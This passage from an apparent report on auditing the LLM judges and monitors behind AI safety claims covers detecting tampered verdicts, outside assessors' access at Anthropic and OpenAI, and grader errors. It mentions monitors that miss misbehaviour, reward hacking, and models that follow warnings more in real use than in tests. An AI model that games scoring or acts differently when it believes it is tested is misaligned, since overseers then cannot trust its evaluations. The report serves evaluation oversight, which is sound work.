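| Compare | The auditor compares saved verdicts with new ones, and new verdicts with the labels | Reporting many verdicts that the judge did not give | Altering a few verdicts within the judge's normal variation |

Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the sum is the random number that determines the sample. This prevents either side from controlling the selection.

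Finally, the auditor compares the new verdicts with the labels, including those on the held-out items, to test how well the judge performs. The auditor also compares the new verdicts with the saved ones to test whether the declared judge produced the original score. If the same judge produced both sets under the same settings, a changed verdict is as likely to go from "pass" to "fail" as from "fail" to "pass". This is true however noisy the judge is, so a developer can't explain away a lopsided result by exaggerating the noise.

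Suppose the pipeline originally flagged 52 transcripts and the developer changed 11 of the judge's verdicts to reach 41. If the judge's verdicts also vary between runs on ten others, five in each direction, the new run will show 16 changes from "pass" to "fail" and five from "fail" to "pass". By chance alone, at least 16 of the 21 changes would go from "pass" to "fail" only 1.3% of the time. A developer who ran the judge several times and saved the most favourable run would also tend to produce a lopsided split.

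A more careful developer would change only three verdicts and report 49 violations. The split would then be eight to five, which chance would equal or exceed 29% of the time. To detect this, the auditor could run the judge ten times on every transcript. If a transcript with a saved "pass" comes back as "fail" all ten times, variation is a poor explanation. If the judge gives identical results on every run, a single mismatch would show that something had changed.

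None of these steps can recover transcripts that the developer discarded before committing. The auditor has to be involved before the agent runs to prevent that. It could issue a numbered list of tasks and require the developer to commit to each log as the run ends, so that a missing number would be obvious. But the developer could still run a task several times in private and submit the best log.

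*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses a broader version of this problem, in which the operator of a computing cluster has to prove that it ran no undeclared work. Its method fingerprints everything that enters or leaves the cluster. That would be a lot to require for one claim about an agent's permissions, but without something like it the auditor has to trust the developer's claim that the submitted runs were the only ones.

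## What outside assessors have been allowed to examine

An auditor needs the developer's consent for almost every test and proof of a judge, because the developer or its suppliers hold the transcripts, the judge and the machines. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms under which outside researchers would work inside the companies. To audit a judge, those researchers would need to rerun it, read its prompt, see its training data, relabel a sample of its verdicts, and publish the result even if unfavourable. The announcements hardly mention judges, so deciding whether the terms allow all of this requires some inference.

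### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

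This is probably enough access to audit a judge. If Anthropic's risk teams can read a judge's prompt and run the judge on saved transcripts, METR presumably can too, and none of the tests for a tuned judge requires knowing the model's architecture. Access to the judge's training data is less certain. Anthropic says that evaluators need to know how it trains its models and how its safeguards work, but an internal grader might not count as a model or a safeguard in this sense.

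Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden material. These terms followed a dispute over publication. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source told Reuters that information a company regards as intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A judge's prompt could easily fit both descriptions. But METR could publish a judge's miss rate without its prompt, so most redactions shouldn't stop METR from reporting an unfavourable finding.

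METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If it found that a grader had missed dangerous answers, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish that. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

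METR has since published reviews of two other parts of the August report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. It had reviewed earlier risk reports with less access. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted sample data from the alignment assessments behind the Claude 4 system card, along with a draft internal critique of the report under review. A reviewer could relabel the verdicts in such a sample, but the result would apply to the rest of the assessment only if the sample were random. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers at the time of the review. An auditor could use a similar checklist to ask how many judge prompts the developer tried and what it measured each time.

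Critics doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, because large banks get teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That seems right for the company as a whole, but auditing one judge is a much smaller job. At 15 minutes per transcript, one person would need about 68 hours to read the 270 transcripts needed to check the invented claim. Six people could therefore audit some of Anthropic's judges, but probably not all, so it would matter which ones were chosen.

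### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each have a different assignment.

Apollo, which tests models for deception and scheming, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend on the accuracy of whatever reads the transcripts. Apollo's first-stage access includes evaluation results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and selected models and training data. That could be enough to relabel some verdicts, but OpenAI's description doesn't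 specify whether Apollo can run the graders.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team had tried 20 judge prompts and kept the one that agreed best with the rules, that would be important evidence of tuning. But if no file recorded the other 19, Apollo could not publish it without OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

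METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closer to measuring missed violations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have overlooked. A monitor does much the same work as a judge, reading what an agent did and flagging apparent violations. METR will be able to sample transcripts from training and evaluation, along with monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. It could therefore read transcripts that a monitor had passed, which is the only way to find violations the monitor missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to a separate assessment of the monitors.

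Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI watch and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

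In an earlier exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary still reported serious vulnerabilities, but the terms kept readers from examining most of the evidence for them. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

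### Transluce's review of OpenAI's evaluations

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to an audit of judges. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, studying how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task). The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* do not mention graders or judges, although the accuracy of scoring ought to be a central question in a study of evaluations.

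Transluce may review selected evaluations, safety-case documents and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. It will also have access to a few models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. With the transcripts and original verdicts, its staff could relabel a random sample for each criterion. One person has about 240 working hours in six weeks. Two separate readings of 270 transcripts, at 15 minutes each, would leave 105 of those hours. Transluce can also use some of its own tools on the available models, and might be able to run a reference judge on the same transcripts.

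The terms don't specify whether Transluce may rerun OpenAI's graders or see the graders' training data. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI selects the evaluations, which is a weakness if it leaves out those with the least reliable scoring. It also supplies the devices and infrastructure, so Transluce would need some way to hide held-out test items from OpenAI, which made the judge. Technical solutions may be available. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in one such arrangement.

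Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. That restriction may be more serious for judges than for the models they score, because a developer can use a model as a grader without releasing it. If one of OpenAI's graders is internal-only, Transluce might be unable to publish its miss rate. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

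Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace. The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The next table gives the likely answers for the arrangements with the most relevant access:

| Arrangement | Rerun the judge? | Read its prompt? | See its training data? | Relabel its verdicts? | Publish an unfavourable finding? |
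|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, for some evaluations | Yes, with redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, for one training run | Yes, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear, but can ask | Probably, for selected evaluations | Unclear, but can ask | Probably, for selected evaluations | Yes, but nothing about internal-only models |

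### Objections to OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes several critics who agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

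Contact with staff is restricted even for Apollo. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR had proposed private staff interviews a month earlier. For an audit of a judge, these restrictions affect the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Transcripts can show that a judge misses violations, but the team's reasons for choosing that judge may be found only in messages or in the memories of the people who chose it. An engineer is also less likely to volunteer that a judge was tuned if the company has to be involved.

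Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back".

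OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process to turn what they learn informally into company statements. This answers some of the objections about staff contact, but OpenAI still decides who talks to assessors and which statements it will support.

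The point about standards is only partly right, because OpenAI could have adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, or the proposals METR has published. Neither has become an accepted rule for the industry, but Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1. Apollo had also written on 1 October that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify its four claims, according to a summary on the page of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Four months with selected material is a start towards such access, and OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase.

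More access also gives assessors more material than they can read. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents had worse judgment and were less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. An auditor who uses AI agents to read a developer's transcripts is adding a second model-based judge, and needs human labels to measure that judge's errors too.

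### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Some of the most useful public evidence about a developer's grader came from an exercise with no embedded auditors. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Each company used its own graders, so neither audited the other's. But OpenAI knew that a competitor would read its results, and it closely examined the transcripts its grader had marked as failures.

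OpenAI (2025) used a version of the StrongREJECT jailbreak test with 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. An automatic grader gave each answer a "badness" score. The main measure, Goodness@0.1, averages 1 minus badness over the most harmful 10% of attempts. On this measure, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from grader mistakes.

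The grader typically made mistakes when a model declined indirectly. In one example, a landlord who despised certain groups of tenants asked how to keep them out while appearing to follow the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen every applicant by the same lawful criteria and what the Fair Housing Act requires. The grader made these errors on every model, but more often on the two Claude models. A judge that works well on its developer's own models may therefore do worse on a competitor's.

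The choice of measure could have made the grader's errors look larger. Suppose a model gives 1,200 answers, 12 of them harmful, and the grader assigns each a badness of 0 or 1. If the worst 10% is taken across all the answers, it contains 120 answers, including the 12 harmful ones, and the correct score is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. If the grader also wrongly assigns a badness of 1 to 24 harmless answers, the score falls to 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. The grader was wrong about only 2% of the answers, but all 24 errors are among the 120 answers that determine the score.

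OpenAI's correction is more credible because it favoured a competitor. It does not establish the grader's error rate, because OpenAI did not report how many answers its researchers read or how many the grader got wrong. The researchers also appear to have read mainly answers that the grader had marked as failures. Reading those answers can reveal false alarms, but not harmful answers that the grader passed.

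Two other examples in the same report show different problems. In a test of whether models obey their system instructions, the models were told to answer only in poems, and a simulated user then said that a friend was having a severe allergic reaction. All the models gave plain medical advice instead of verse. The evaluation counted this as a failure, although OpenAI considered it the right behaviour. The grader may have applied the rubric correctly, in which case the rubric was at fault. In a test of factual questions that each have exactly one correct answer, a model had to name the second video uploaded to YouTube. The grader accepted a reply from Opus 4 that, in the part OpenAI quotes, says the video is difficult to identify and gives no title. OpenAI suggests that the rubric rewards careful answers, but the grader may instead have made an error, even though OpenAI chose this test partly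 because it is easy to grade.

Anthropic's half of the exercise relied more on a judge. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4 score about 1,250 long simulated conversations for each behaviour. The judge did not see which model it was scoring unless the model identified itself. Hiding the model's identity reduces the risk of favouritism, but Opus 4 was also one of the models tested and might have scored its own style more favourably even without recognizing it.

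Bowman and colleagues describe automated scoring of such conversations as "not completely reliable" and consider it most dependable for serious misuse. They withheld the scores for deception and self-preservation because the agent that set up those scenarios often failed to carry them out, and the judge often lost track of what the models' actions had led to. The highest-scoring transcripts tended to be convoluted rather than alarming. Rule-based checks for these behaviours are also hard to write, so the judge struggled where an auditor would have little else to rely on. Withholding the scores was the right decision, but it depended on the researchers reading enough transcripts to notice the problem.

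### What developers disclose about scoring

By December 2026, OpenAI had published a broader account of how it measures alignment. It uses fixed evaluations, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. All three methods need a way to judge whether the model misbehaved. The account doesn't specify whether a program, a person or a model applies the criteria in the fixed evaluations, and it gives no error rates for graders.

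OpenAI is more open about its monitors, which it says may miss misbehaviour. It also says that it validates the searching agents' findings before turning them into new fixed tests, but it does not describe the validation. In some tests, a separate language model simulates the responses of the agent's tools, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal to the agent that the environment is artificial. An auditor would want to know about that model too, since an error in a simulated response could make an agent's action look better or worse than it was.

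Auditing a judge is only one part of checking a safety claim, because an accurate judge would not solve every problem OpenAI describes. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Even if a judge had scored those tests accurately, the scores would have overstated how often the models ignored warnings in real use.

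Disclosure also has to cover the version of the judge the developer actually used. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute could not test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. Unless a developer commits to a judge before an audit, it could change the judge afterward and leave the auditor in a similar position.

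Company guidance on outside testing has focused on the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. More recent OpenAI guidance lists what to report when testing a safeguard, including the configuration, the attack methods, the software around the model and the effort allowed. An equivalent list for judges would closely resemble Epstein's adjudication statement.

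### What standards and laws require

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has the most developed scheme for grading audits. MINT Research notes that it defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits to continuous checks meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week pilot would sit towards the lower end. METR's placement inside Anthropic is closer to continuous checking, but still far from the proofs that the highest level would need.

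In the parts that bear on scoring, Brundage and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum come closest to the problem of an unreliable judge when they mention scoring rubrics. A rubric helps an auditor decide what the judge should have concluded, but not how often it reached that conclusion. An auditor could have excellent access to a company and still accept a judge's scores without measuring how often the judge missed something.

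The EU AI Act gives public authorities stronger powers. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from the provider. For models that pose systemic risk, Annex XI requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategy, including its criteria, its metrics and how it identified limitations. None of these provisions mentions automatic graders or judges. The Commission could probably use Article 91 to ask for a judge's prompt and error rates. Access under Article 92 is less certain to help, because it applies to the model under evaluation, and the judge may be another company's model.

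California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. This could make it easier to hold careless auditors to account, but it would not by itself let them inspect a developer's judge.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its "safety controls". That term clearly covers a monitor that can stop an agent, but it might not cover a judge that only produces the numbers in a system card. A developer could arguably meet the commitment without letting anyone examine such a judge.

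### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers currently choose their own assessors, and METR does a large share of the work. Besides its projects at Anthropic and OpenAI, it ran an exercise in February and March 2026 with both companies, as well as Google and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance is useful, but if METR tended to overlook problems with judges, its assessments of all four companies could have the same gap.

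A market with many auditors would reduce this dependence. It would add people, which would help with Krell's objection, and let specialists examine the areas they know. SecureBio, for example, is better placed than a general auditor to judge whether a grader has recognized dangerous biology. Competing auditors might also find each other's mistakes if they could examine the same records.

Keller Scholl objects that such a market rewards speed and low cost. This problem seems especially likely in audits of judges, because the weakest test is also the cheapest. An auditor can calculate a judge's agreement with the rules in an afternoon, while relabelling judge-only verdicts takes weeks of skilled reading and is more likely to produce a result the client dislikes. If auditors can call either test an independent assessment, a developer that wants a quick and favourable report will hire one who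 calculates agreement.

Transluce has refused payment for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure. But it still needs OpenAI's permission to enter the building and hopes to return in 2027, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel. Setting the same minimum work for every auditor would address the objection more directly. For a judge, the minimum could be to blindly relabel a random sample of judge-only verdicts, large enough to test the claim being audited. Auditors could then compete on price only after agreeing to do this work, and it would help further if someone other than the developer chose among them.
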